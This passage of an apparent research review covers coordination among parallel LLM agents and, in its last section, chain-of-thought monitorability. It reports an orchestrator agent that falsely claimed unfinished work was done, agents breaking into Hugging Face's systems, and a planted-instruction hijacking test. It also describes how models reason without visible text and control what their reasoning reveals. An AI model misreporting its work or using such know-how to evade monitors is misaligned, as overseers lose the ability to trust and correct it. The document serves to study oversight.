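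*Project Sid* claims that incoherence grows exponentially with the number of independent output modules. It gives no measurements of this, only a comparison with split-brain patients whose hands fight. Arithmetic partly supports the claim. The number of pairs of modules that could conflict grows only roughly with the square of the number of modules, from 45 pairs for ten modules to 190 for twenty. But if each module independently has a 90% chance of fitting the plan, the chance that they all fit shrinks exponentially, from 35% for ten modules to 12% for twenty. Altera's modules aren't independent, though, because they all read and write a shared record of the agent's state.

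Altera's experiments don't show what the Cognitive Controller adds either, because even the stripped-down baseline kept it, along with memory and the module that carries out actions. In one experiment, 25 agents gathered items alone and found an average of 17 different kinds in half an hour. They found fewer when Altera removed the module that compares the expected result of each action with the actual one, which is evidence that agents benefit from checking what their actions achieved. In another, agents in a village stopped settling into distinct roles when they lost the module for social awareness. None of the experiments measured how often an agent's words and actions diverge.

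### One winning thought per cycle

Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, makes the cycle strictly serial. This design, Global Workspace Agents, applies global workspace theory to a group of language-model agents. Each turn of the cycle has four phases:

1. An attention agent retrieves relevant memories and adds them to a shared state.
2. A generator agent proposes several thoughts, and a critic scores each from −5 to +5.
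3. A third agent picks one winning thought, using the scores only as advice, and decides whether to reply or think further.
4. The winning thought enters working memory. If the system is going to reply, another agent puts the thought into words.

The next turn can't begin until all four phases have finished. To prevent goal drift, the software starts every turn by inserting a fixed text called the Core Self, which holds the system's identity, objectives and ethical limits. It also makes the generator more random if recent thoughts become too similar.

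Shang reports no experiments, so we don't know whether any of this works. The Core Self should help when the system condenses its working memory, since a summary might otherwise leave out the goal. But repeating the goal may not be enough, because the simulated fund managers that Arike and colleagues tested had their goal in context throughout and some still drifted from it. The Core Self also doesn't depend on the workspace, since software could insert the same text into fifty parallel threads.

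### Removing or shrinking the workspace

Programmers have built workspaces for decades. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention CMattie, a 1990s program that scheduled university seminars by exchanging messages with people. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021), Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues trained neural networks whose modules compete to write to a few shared memory slots that all modules can read. Goyal and colleagues describe limited write access as a way to maintain coherence. *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (2023) uses a similar shared store for different kinds of input. Researchers have mostly judged such networks by task performance, which can show that a workspace helps but not what it does.

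Removing the workspace is a more informative test. Phua (2025) did this in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, using small trained agents whose workspace had four slots. Removing some of the slots did limited damage, but switching off the whole workspace made the measures of information access collapse. However, the part of the agent that chose actions got its information from the workspace, so the design made this result likely, and it is weak evidence that agents in general need a workspace. Phua also found that broadcasting amplified noise inside the agent, which suggests that a workspace can spread errors as efficiently as good decisions.

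*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) tests more precisely what a workspace contributes. In its small language model, one module tracks who holds each object and another tracks where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine the two. With the workspace on, it answered 98% of such questions correctly. Switching the workspace off lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on these questions and by at most 2.3 points on questions that one module could answer alone.

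The researchers also swapped messages between runs to see how the modules used them. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers replace the first module's message with one from a run in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The second module will answer "room" if it ignores the message, "kitchen" if the message already contains the finished answer, and "hospital" if it takes Bill's name from the message and looks up his location in its own memory. It combined the message with its memory in this last way in 97% of cases.

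But this cooperation didn't depend on a bottleneck. The modules still cooperated when He and Wu replaced the competition for the workspace with fixed, equal weights, and when modules sent messages directly to each other. In another version, one module could read all the facts, and it learned to answer without the broadcast. Two such models still got 2,017 of 2,048 questions right with the broadcast silenced. So modules need some channel when each lacks information the other has, but the channel doesn't have to be narrow or central. The experiment tested how modules combine facts, though, and a model that answers questions one at a time has no conflicting goals to reconcile.

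A limit on intake may still be useful. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes a simulated settlement in which five rule-based agents draw water and mine ore. A gate controls which of an agent's observations become lasting beliefs. Without the gate, the average number of stored beliefs rose from 817 to about 44,000, and the number of successful acts in a simulated week fell from 16.7 to 5.7. Each version had only three runs, and removing the gate also removed a filter for novelty, so the drop can't be attributed to capacity alone. Simple rule-based agents may also cope with clutter much worse than language models do.

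The settlement also has a central ledger, which checks every attempted act against the state of the world, then records it or refuses it with a reason. Agents could disagree about whether the water in the cistern was sweet or brackish, but the settlement still had a single history. When the researchers replaced the rule-based agents with language models, the ledger again never accepted the same work twice. This design is close to the formal idea of passing all commitments through one small stage while everything else runs in parallel.

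The ledger can only reject actions, though. When Marsden and colleagues told agents about a batch of goods that didn't exist, the agents that trusted the source made about 900 futile attempts per run to act on the report. The ledger rejected every attempt, which protected the record but couldn't stop the agents from wasting time.

### Teams with and without an orchestrator

The largest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and architecture, with the same tools, prompts and total budget of tokens. The best models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now well behind the leaders. The five architectures were:

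- a single agent
- independent agents, whose outputs the system simply joins together
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator directs subagents and checks their work
- a decentralised team, whose members debate until they agree
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between subagents

| Architecture | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level error factor | Logical contradictions |
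|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 12.3–18.7% |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 16.8% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 9.1% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 11.5% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | Not reported |

The figure of 17.2 estimates, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. It doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times, and the ratios in the table, which are calculated from the average success rates, are lower still. The log-based factor didn't significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams.

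A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also shows that 17.2 can't be a ratio of failures. Suppose n agents each do one part of a task, each part has an independent chance p of containing an error, and one surviving error spoils the result. The chance of failure is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is never more than n times p. With four agents, the most in the main comparison, and a 10% chance of error each, the team fails 34% of the time, or 3.4 times as often as one agent. If a hub catches three-quarters of the errors, the team fails 9.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent.

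In this model the hub helps by catching errors, and other agents could do that too. The results of Kim and colleagues fit this. Teams that debated solved about as many tasks as teams with an orchestrator, and only the independent agents, which nobody checked, did clearly worse overall. The orchestrator's ability also seemed to matter less than the subagents'. In a web-browsing test that mixed strong and weak models, centralised teams with strong subagents beat those with a strong orchestrator in all three model families. (Finding things on the web may simply depend mostly on whoever is searching.)

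The type of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9% and a centralised team scored 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One subagent could study company filings while another read the news. But independent agents also gained 57%, so most of the benefit did not require a controller.

On a planning test set in Minecraft, every team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting needed to be done separately. A single thread is evidently useful when each step depends on the one before. This advantage comes from the structure of the task, so it would hold even for an agent with perfectly stable goals.

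### Acting before the thinking is finished

A single agent can also do without a strict queue. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of Qwen, an open model, share memory and can see one another's work as it appears. One copy can think about a problem while another summarises the first copy's progress for the user. The copies needed no special training, unlike models trained to handle several streams.

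In the video game Doom, a slow routine decided on a course of action, such as turning right until the agent was aiming at an enemy, and a fast one converted it into moves. The agent reacted much sooner than one that stopped to think before every move, and it kept most of the benefit of thinking. In another test, agents watched 34 computer systems for faults such as memory leaks. The sequential agent identified 21 correctly after reading all the logs, and the asynchronous agent identified 19 after reading an average of 55% of them. A sequential agent that was also allowed to answer early identified 16. With so few cases, these differences could easily be due to chance.

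These agents handled overlapping events without finishing one before starting the next, which counts against the idea that an agent must work through everything in a single queue. They are weaker evidence against the need for a single decision point, because each routine had its own job, and in Doom only one of them chose the moves. The framework also provides locks for routines that write to the same report, since their text could otherwise get mixed up. Yakushev and colleagues warn that a fast routine might take a harmful action before slower reasoning or monitoring can stop it.

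### A throughput test that a lock can pass

Researchers can use Nagarajan's test to look for a serial stage in an agent even if they can't see how it works inside. The agent does two hard tasks together, and a fully parallel system scores about 1. Nagarajan tried the test on groups of small language models with 15 coding tasks. In the workspace version, the models proposed solutions, and in each round an orchestrator chose a winner and broadcast it to all of them. This version scored 0.08, while a version without a shared workspace scored 0.25. A control with the same computing power and no shared serial stage scored 1.0.

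A simple lock passes the test for a workspace because the test measures only finished work. If two tasks each take ten minutes and the time limit is ten minutes, a lock lets the first task run and makes the second wait. At the deadline, one task is complete and the other hasn't started, so the score is 0.5. A workspace that finished one task before admitting the other would also score 0.5.

The actual score of 0.08 is so far below 0.5 that waiting alone may not explain it. The system may have alternated between the tasks and finished neither. The parallel version's score of 0.25 is also far below 1, which Nagarajan attributes to competition for computing resources. A low score is therefore hard to interpret without a good control.

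A second test is meant to rule out a simple lock. It adds a monitor that reviews the winning solution and enters a rival one in the next round. Across 67 tasks, the monitor helped most on hard tasks and slightly hurt on easy ones, where it sometimes replaced a correct answer. If W is the system's accuracy without the monitor's proposals, the ratio of its accuracy with them to W was roughly

R = 2.60 − 1.66 × W

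By this formula, the monitor does harm only when W is above about 96%. Chance could also explain some of the slope, because a system that did badly by chance the first time will tend to do better the second time, with or without a monitor. Unlike a lock, a reviewer that intervenes too readily can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and a reviewer doesn't need a workspace.

### Compute, information and success

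Kim and colleagues matched the total number of tokens at about 4,800 per trial, so each agent in a team of four had only 1,200, some of which it used for messages. This small allowance may partly explain why the teams did poorly at planning. For the asynchronous agents, counting steps understates the amount of computation. In the log test, the asynchronous agent needed 3,837 steps, compared with 8,452 for the sequential one, but each step could produce a token for every active routine. With about two routines active on average, it produced nearly as many tokens as the sequential agent, so it saved more time than computation.

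Adding a controller also changes how information is shared. In the centralised teams, the orchestrator saw every subagent's results and could ask for another round of work, while nothing in the independent system compared the results. The debating teams shared information without a controller and did about as well as the centralised teams, which suggests that shared information and checking explain much of the difference. The evidence from Altera has the same problem, because its controller both makes the decision and tells the talking module about it. Telling the talking module might have been enough to prevent Bob's mistake about the pickaxe.

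Finally, most of these studies measure task success, which is a poor proxy for goal coherence. The centralised teams contradicted themselves less than the debating teams but didn't solve more tasks. Success also depends on how hard the problem is, so a united team can fail, and a team can succeed even after its members have worked against each other. None of these studies put a team under the kind of pressure that made some single-threaded fund managers drift. Under that pressure, a controller might have kept the team on its goal, or it might have drifted and directed every subagent away from the goal.

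## Reports from systems that run many AI agents in parallel

Some companies now run hundreds of agents on one project for days or weeks, many more agents than controlled comparisons use. Their reports are the best record of how such systems fail, but weaker evidence of why, because the companies choose which projects to write about, often change several things at once, and rarely repeat a project with a single agent.

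### The 2025 dispute over single-threaded agents

In June 2025, two companies published advice that seemed contradictory. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued that engineers should keep an agent to one thread. Yan reasoned that every action involves unstated decisions, and agents that can't see each other's work will make those decisions differently. If two subagents build a copy of the game Flappy Bird, both may follow their instructions, yet one may draw a background in the style of Super Mario while the other makes a bird that doesn't match it.

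Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an orchestrator that sends several subagents to search the web in parallel. On the company's own research test, this system beat a single agent by 90%. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic found that the number of tokens an agent used explained most of the differences in performance on a web-search test.

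The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic warned that most coding has fewer tasks that can be done in parallel than research does, and Yan observed that the subagents in Anthropic's coding tool usually only answered questions while the main agent wrote the code. It makes sense that parallel agents caught on first in research, because searches can't undo each other the way edits can. Within eight months, though, an Anthropic researcher had sixteen agents editing the same program.

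### Training an orchestrator to delegate

In an agent swarm, an orchestrator creates subagents as needed and runs many at the same time. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2.5 model to do this with up to 100 subagents. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the training changed only the orchestrator. A correct final answer doesn't prove that every subagent did its part well, so rewarding them all for it would have reinforced some poor work.

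The orchestrator practised on many tasks and received a reward for each attempt:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. It is meant to counter what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything in one thread although it could delegate. An orchestrator could exploit that reward by creating subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards subtasks that the subagents finish. The last term measures success at the task, and it is the only one left by the end of training because the weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero.

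Moonshot describes serial collapse as a local optimum, a habit that is better than its near alternatives but not the best available. If so, serial collapse doesn't show that one thread works better. An orchestrator that is still bad at delegating presumably gets more reward by doing the work itself, so it never practices delegating enough to improve.

Moonshot also limited how long a run could take by counting "critical steps", the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another:

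critical steps = Σₜ (Mₜ + maxᵢ Sₜ,ᵢ)

Here Mₜ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and Sₜ,ᵢ is the number subagent i takes. Suppose the orchestrator spends one step creating three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 31 steps, although the agents took 53 between them. Splitting the longest job into two of 15 steps would cut the count to 16. Adding a subagent with a five-step job would not change the count, so the orchestrator gains nothing by creating subagents that don't shorten the longest job.

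During training, the model's accuracy and its use of parallel subagents rose together. But Moonshot chose training tasks that are hard to finish in sequence and set a limit that favours parallel work, so the result doesn't prove that parallel work is better in general.

The main test was BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

| Arrangement | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
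|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60.6% | Not reported |
| One agent that clears its context when full | 74.9% | 83.2% |
| Agent swarm | 78.4% | 86.3% |

The swarm beat the plain single agent by 17.8 percentage points, but the single agent that cleared its context by only 3.5. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from handling limited context, which a swarm does by giving each subagent its own context and passing only the relevant results to the orchestrator. The clearer advantage was speed. On a test of collecting many facts from the web, the swarm reached the same score as a single agent in at most a third of the time, and sometimes in less than a quarter.

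K2.6, which Kimi released later in 2026, can run 300 subagents over 4,000 steps. In one of the company's examples, 100 subagents matched a person's CV to 100 jobs and wrote a different version for each. Tasks like this scale easily because the subagents hardly affect each other. Employers would be unlikely to notice if two of the CVs contradicted each other.

Other companies have published less about where their agents' coordination comes from. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Public documentation for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code covers how people run parallel agents, but not whether the companies trained the models to work together.

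### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the C language into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler could compile Linux.

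The team had no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file naming the task in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control software made the second choose another. Agents working on different tasks could still edit the same code, so their edits often conflicted and they had to merge them.

The agents got most of their common direction from tests. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. But Linux was one enormous task, and when the agents moved on to it, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes. As a result, sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have.

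Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A new test compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result didn't work, the fault was in the selected files. Different agents therefore found different bugs, and they could work in parallel again. (They later had to look for pairs of files that failed only in combination.)

This episode is one of the more informative in the builders' reports because the agents stayed the same while their environment changed. The agents stopped undoing each other's work once a person split one large task into many small ones. Their coherence depended at least as much on the tests as on anything in the agents.

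The tests also limited the compiler. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini had to add stricter automatic checks. The compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's with all optimisations off. Willison (2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But Carlini didn't give a single agent the same budget, so nobody knows whether it would have produced a better or worse compiler, though it would probably have taken longer.

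### Replacing locks with planners

Cursor, which makes a code editor, began with a similar system and had much less success. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes agents of equal rank that claimed tasks through one shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Carlini's agents may have avoided these problems because each task had its own lock, though they also used a newer model.

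Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent read it. That was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for the whole project, so they stayed busy for long periods without making progress. Agents can evidently fail to serve a goal even when their actions don't conflict.

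The next designs gave the agents different roles. One version in Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* had a lead agent that planned the work, assigned it, reviewed it and merged the results. This agent paused at random, did work itself, created only a few narrow tasks and reported that it had finished when it hadn't. Lin thinks the agent had too many roles at once. Its habit of doing the work itself resembles serial collapse.

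In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand parts of the goal to subplanners, which can divide their parts further. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the code, without contacting other workers, and then reports to the planner that assigned the task. The report describes the work, any concerns, and any departures from the plan, so planners can adjust. Hundreds of workers used this system to build a web browser, making about 1,000 changes an hour at the peak of a week-long run.

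Cursor also removed two serial stages. One was an integrator, an agent that checked and merged every worker's output and soon became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. The other was a rule that the code had to be completely correct before every change. Under this rule, one typing error could stop the whole project while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin found that errors stayed few and fairly constant without the rule, though the program would still need a final round of repairs before release.

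Cursor therefore kept a single decision point for the overall goal and removed the ones that every change had to pass through. This fits the formal argument that only some decisions need a fixed order. But Cursor's experience isn't a controlled test, because it also changed its models, prompts and roles, and Lin thinks the prompts mattered most.

The planners didn't eliminate drift either. Cursor still had to restart agents periodically, and it told them to rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, so that old plans wouldn't pile up. Some agents ran for far too long. Training might help with that, but Zhang, who reviewed 84 works up to May 2026, found no method for training an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

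A clear structure can also spread a bad instruction. When Cursor told its agents to implement the web's technical standards, they spent their time on features that few websites use. They followed the instruction faithfully, but it didn't express what Cursor wanted.

### Separate files and the wrong theorem

*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) reports a similar problem in mathematics. Its agents wrote a proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The proof was of a theorem about matrix-product states, which describe chains of quantum particles. The theorem gives the conditions under which two such descriptions represent the same states.

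An orchestrator assigned separate files to three to five subagents at a time so that their edits shouldn't overlap, though nothing stopped a subagent from editing another's file. After merging the results, the orchestrator rebuilt the whole project to check that the pieces fitted together. The agents also shared a "blueprint", a readable outline of the mathematics with links to the code, and notes on what they had tried.

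The worst errors were in the statements the agents were proving. Early on, they added an assumption that holds for only a small class of cases, and many later results depended on it. Lean accepted the proofs because they were valid, but the theorem was narrower than the one the physicists wanted.

In another case, the agents needed to know how repeated copies of one component contribute to a chain of N particles. They treated the contribution as if it settled down to some value other than zero as the chain grew. With two copies of weights 1 and −1, the contribution is

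1ᴺ + (−1)ᴺ

This is 2 when N is even and 0 when N is odd, so it does not converge. The agents had again proved something narrower than the intended theorem. In a third episode, they wrote about 2,000 lines of code and a chapter of the blueprint on empty cases, such as chains with no particles.

People reviewed the blueprint six times, with help from separate review agents, and found 10 to 30 problems each time. Once they pointed out a wrong statement, the agents could usually repair the proof themselves.

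Lu and colleagues describe these errors as drift from the intended statement. This is a clear case of goal drift in a system whose parts all fitted together, and the orchestrator didn't prevent it. Separate files can prevent editing conflicts, and a full build can show which pieces don't fit, but neither can show that every agent is working towards the wrong theorem. A single agent might have drifted too, but the physicists didn't try one on the whole project, and they doubt that one session could have kept track of all the material.

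### Agreeing too early

Sharing more information doesn't always help a team of agents search for an answer. The team can settle on the first plausible candidate, because each agent reads about it and starts looking for evidence to support it. Moonshot advertises its Kimi swarm as a remedy that "avoids groupthink structurally". The subagents work in separate contexts, but they all report to one orchestrator, which could still settle on an answer too soon.

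*ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which up to 16 subagents work on a question and post their findings on a shared board. For some tasks, the orchestrator lets a subagent post on the board but not read it. In a controlled experiment, removing this restriction raised the share of runs in which the team gave its first candidate as the answer although it was wrong from 22.3% to 32.2%, and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. The isolation was incomplete even with the restriction, since 14.8% of the isolated search tasks came with instructions that named a candidate already on the board.

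ArcticSwarm also delays the final answer until an agent that worked on the question and a separate reviewer have both approved it, and the system has assigned a search for alternatives. If this takes too long, the system can answer anyway. Removing these requirements and the earlier checks lowered accuracy by 5.9 points. But three runs without the checks, combined by majority vote, recovered about half of the loss and used 31% fewer tokens than one full run.

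The full system answered 82.6% of 830 questions correctly with Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model. MiroFlow, another multi-agent system, reached 70.6% with the same model and tools. The experiment concerns beliefs more than goals, since all the agents had the same goal throughout, to answer correctly. Still, it shows that broadcasting every result immediately can lead agents to agree before they have good reason to.

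### Counting the failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures collected from several multi-agent systems into 14 kinds under three headings: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. Design problems were the most common. About a third of the failures involved misalignment between agents, such as ignoring what another agent said or withholding information it needed. Many of the others, such as repeating steps or disobeying instructions, can also happen to a single agent. The counts therefore show how teams of agents fail, but not whether they fail more often than single agents.

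*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested orchestrators on 400 examples of eight kinds of task. The orchestrator couldn't use tools or solve the task alone, so it had to delegate. A language model graded how well each orchestrator divided the work, assigned it and combined the results. Combining the results consistently received the lowest grades. This is a problem for the idea that a central decision-maker will keep a team coherent, because the orchestrator may be weakest at reconciling what the other agents have done.

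Running more subagents didn't reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. K2.5 was trained as an orchestrator but averaged 32.81 points in that role, compared with 50.49 for GPT-5.4. Its training may not have carried over well to an unfamiliar system.

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.05 points as an orchestrator and 23.76 alone. The orchestrator could also give work to other models, so this isn't a clean comparison of several threads with one. When Haiku could delegate, its score for understanding large sets of documents rose from 16.10 to 40.36, but its score for finding and downloading files fell from 40.11 to 34.30.

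## Reading an agent's reasoning when it runs in one stream or several

The physicists whose agents proved too narrow a theorem found the mistake by reading the outline the agents had written alongside the proof. People who oversee a single agent can often read the chain of thought it writes before it acts, which is more direct than an outline. How much they learn depends on how much of its reasoning the agent has to do in that text.

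### Why long reasoning needs text

A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, each building on the results of the layers below. One forward pass can therefore do only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before. This limit is the model's serial depth. A longer prompt doesn't raise it, because a layer can read earlier tokens' results only from lower layers. An ordinary transformer can carry a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom only by writing a token and reading it back in.

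If a task needs D dependent steps and a model can do at most d of them in one pass, the number of times that intermediate results must go through written tokens is at least

⌈D/d⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. In a treasure hunt with 500 clues, each giving the place of the next, a model that could follow 50 clues per pass would have to write something down at least nine times. The text is a serial bottleneck, and unlike the one in a human brain, other people can read what passes through it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, observe that prompting a model to think out loud makes it more capable and also moves more of the relevant computation into ordinary language.

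The argument has three limits. First, the model could get through the hunt by writing only nine place names, and an overseer reading them would not learn why it wanted the treasure. Second, some tasks need less depth than they appear to. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 dependent additions, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds. Third, a model might decide in a single pass to lie to a customer, so the argument mainly covers plans that take long reasoning to work out.

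### How much models do without writing

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, published results from its tests of models before release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

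In one test, models had to solve maths problems without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a student good at competition maths about 40 minutes. The earlier models in the test only solved problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

Student-minutes estimate a problem's difficulty, not the number of dependent steps in solving it. A model might solve a 40-minute problem by recalling a trick that the student has to discover, or by trying several approaches in parallel within one pass. So the result doesn't show that serial depth has grown almost sevenfold, but it does mean that an overseer can no longer assume that solving a problem this difficult will leave a written trace.

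In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model, the version before any training as an assistant, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The link makes sense because the base model's training rewards it for predicting each token in one pass, with no chance to make notes first.

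draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two. Correlation can't separate the possible causes, since larger models tend to predict text better and also to have more layers. Still, if the pattern holds, companies will make their models harder to read just by improving them in the usual way.

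Wang and colleagues also found that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Looping, for example, would raise serial depth directly, because the model runs its activity through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If the model in the treasure hunt looped four times, it could follow 200 clues per pass and would need to write only two intermediate results instead of nine. draganover cites a news report that Astra is a looped transformer. Whatever the cause, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

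### What one visible stream reveals

Reading the chain of thought is still worthwhile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that it can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI judged that a chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, and it does not show how many false alarms the same monitor would have raised.

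Researchers measure both kinds of mistake with a score used in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's evaluations:

score = (share of bad cases flagged) × (share of harmless cases cleared)

Yan and colleagues compared nine language-model monitors on chains of thought from many tasks, using a score that is zero for a monitor that flags everything or nothing. When they asked about specific behaviours, the best monitor for each scored 97% on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), 95% on sabotage, 65% on deception and only 44% on reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task). A monitor that caught two-thirds of the bad cases and cleared two-thirds of the harmless ones would also score 44%. The monitors may have missed evidence in the chains of thought, or the chains of thought may not have contained any.

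A model may also control what it writes in its reasoning. UK AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed, the test doesn't show how often they do this unprompted. An earlier OpenAI study found that models controlled their reasoning less well after additional training, whereas Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. The kind of training may explain the difference.

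Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for helping a reader predict the model's output. The stage improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning other training had made harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without that problem. But a chain of thought can predict an answer without giving the real reasons for it, and this kind of reward doesn't force a model to write down steps it can do internally.

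### One model that writes in several streams

The multi-stream models of Su and colleagues, which fill in one row of a table with each forward pass, put more of an agent's activity into text at once. If yₜ⁽ʰ⁾ is the token in stream h at row t, the probability of the whole table is

p(all streams) = ∏ₕ ∏ₜ p(yₜ⁽ʰ⁾ | rows 1 to t − 1 of every stream)

A check on some of the training data was slightly looser than this formula because it let a token depend on tokens in the same row from lower-numbered streams.

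Extra streams let a model produce more tokens per pass, but they don't make each pass deeper. With ten streams, a chain of dependent steps can still advance by only one pass per row of ten tokens, so long reasoning must go through text and the argument from serial depth still holds. But intermediate results can now appear in any of the ten streams, so an overseer who reads only the main one is no longer guaranteed to see them.

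To test whether the format hurts performance, Su and colleagues trained small 1.7-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3 to work on an answer in one stream while the question was still arriving in another. They compared these with models trained in the ordinary single-stream format.

| Test | 1.7B, one stream | 1.7B, parallel streams | 4B, one stream | 4B, parallel streams |
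|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 90.6% | 89.5% | 89.4% | 88.9% |
| Competition maths | 48.2% | 51.6% | 60.8% | 64.0% |
| Logic | 61.6% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| Reading comprehension | 51.7% | 53.5% | 75.1% | 74.7% |

Accuracy barely changed, while the delay before the answer fell by 17% to 47%. When a third stream audited the solution as it appeared, accuracy on the logic test was about the same as when a single-stream model reviewed its answer afterwards, and the delay was over 40% shorter. On competition maths, the auditor mostly corrected the format of answers, not the reasoning.

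Separate streams also made models harder to hijack. In one test, the researchers planted an instruction in the text a model had to work on. A single-stream model obeyed it 76% of the time, compared with 42% for a model that received the developer's instructions in a separate stream. A planted instruction is an attempt to replace an agent's goal, so this is modest evidence that parallel streams can protect goals as well as endanger them.

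### Whether extra streams reveal more

For the monitorability experiments, Su and colleagues trained larger models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, to use ten streams, one for the user's input, one for the answer and eight for thinking. Versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the training data, 3,864 conversations of about 100 rows each. Each thinking stream had a role, such as analysis, scepticism, curiosity or free association.

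The models learned the format from this small amount of data. In one run, a user asked the 27B model for an essay on caffeine and sleep, then interrupted to ask for a haiku about a cat. Within a few rows, the new request appeared in the thinking streams and the model started on the haiku. An overseer watching that run could have seen the goal change as it happened.

GPT-5.4-mini then judged the reasoning and answers of the ten-stream models and of the ordinary models they came from, which wrote a single chain of thought.

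| What the judge found | 8B, one chain | 8B, ten streams | 27B, one chain | 27B, ten streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning mentions possible monitoring | 37% | 84% | 90% | 96% |
| The reasoning mentions it but the answer doesn't | 37% | 58% | 78% | 74% |
| The judge names the right kind of covert behaviour | 30% | 43% | 26% | 44% |
| The reasoning raises a concern that the answer omits | 7% | 42% | 6% | 44% |

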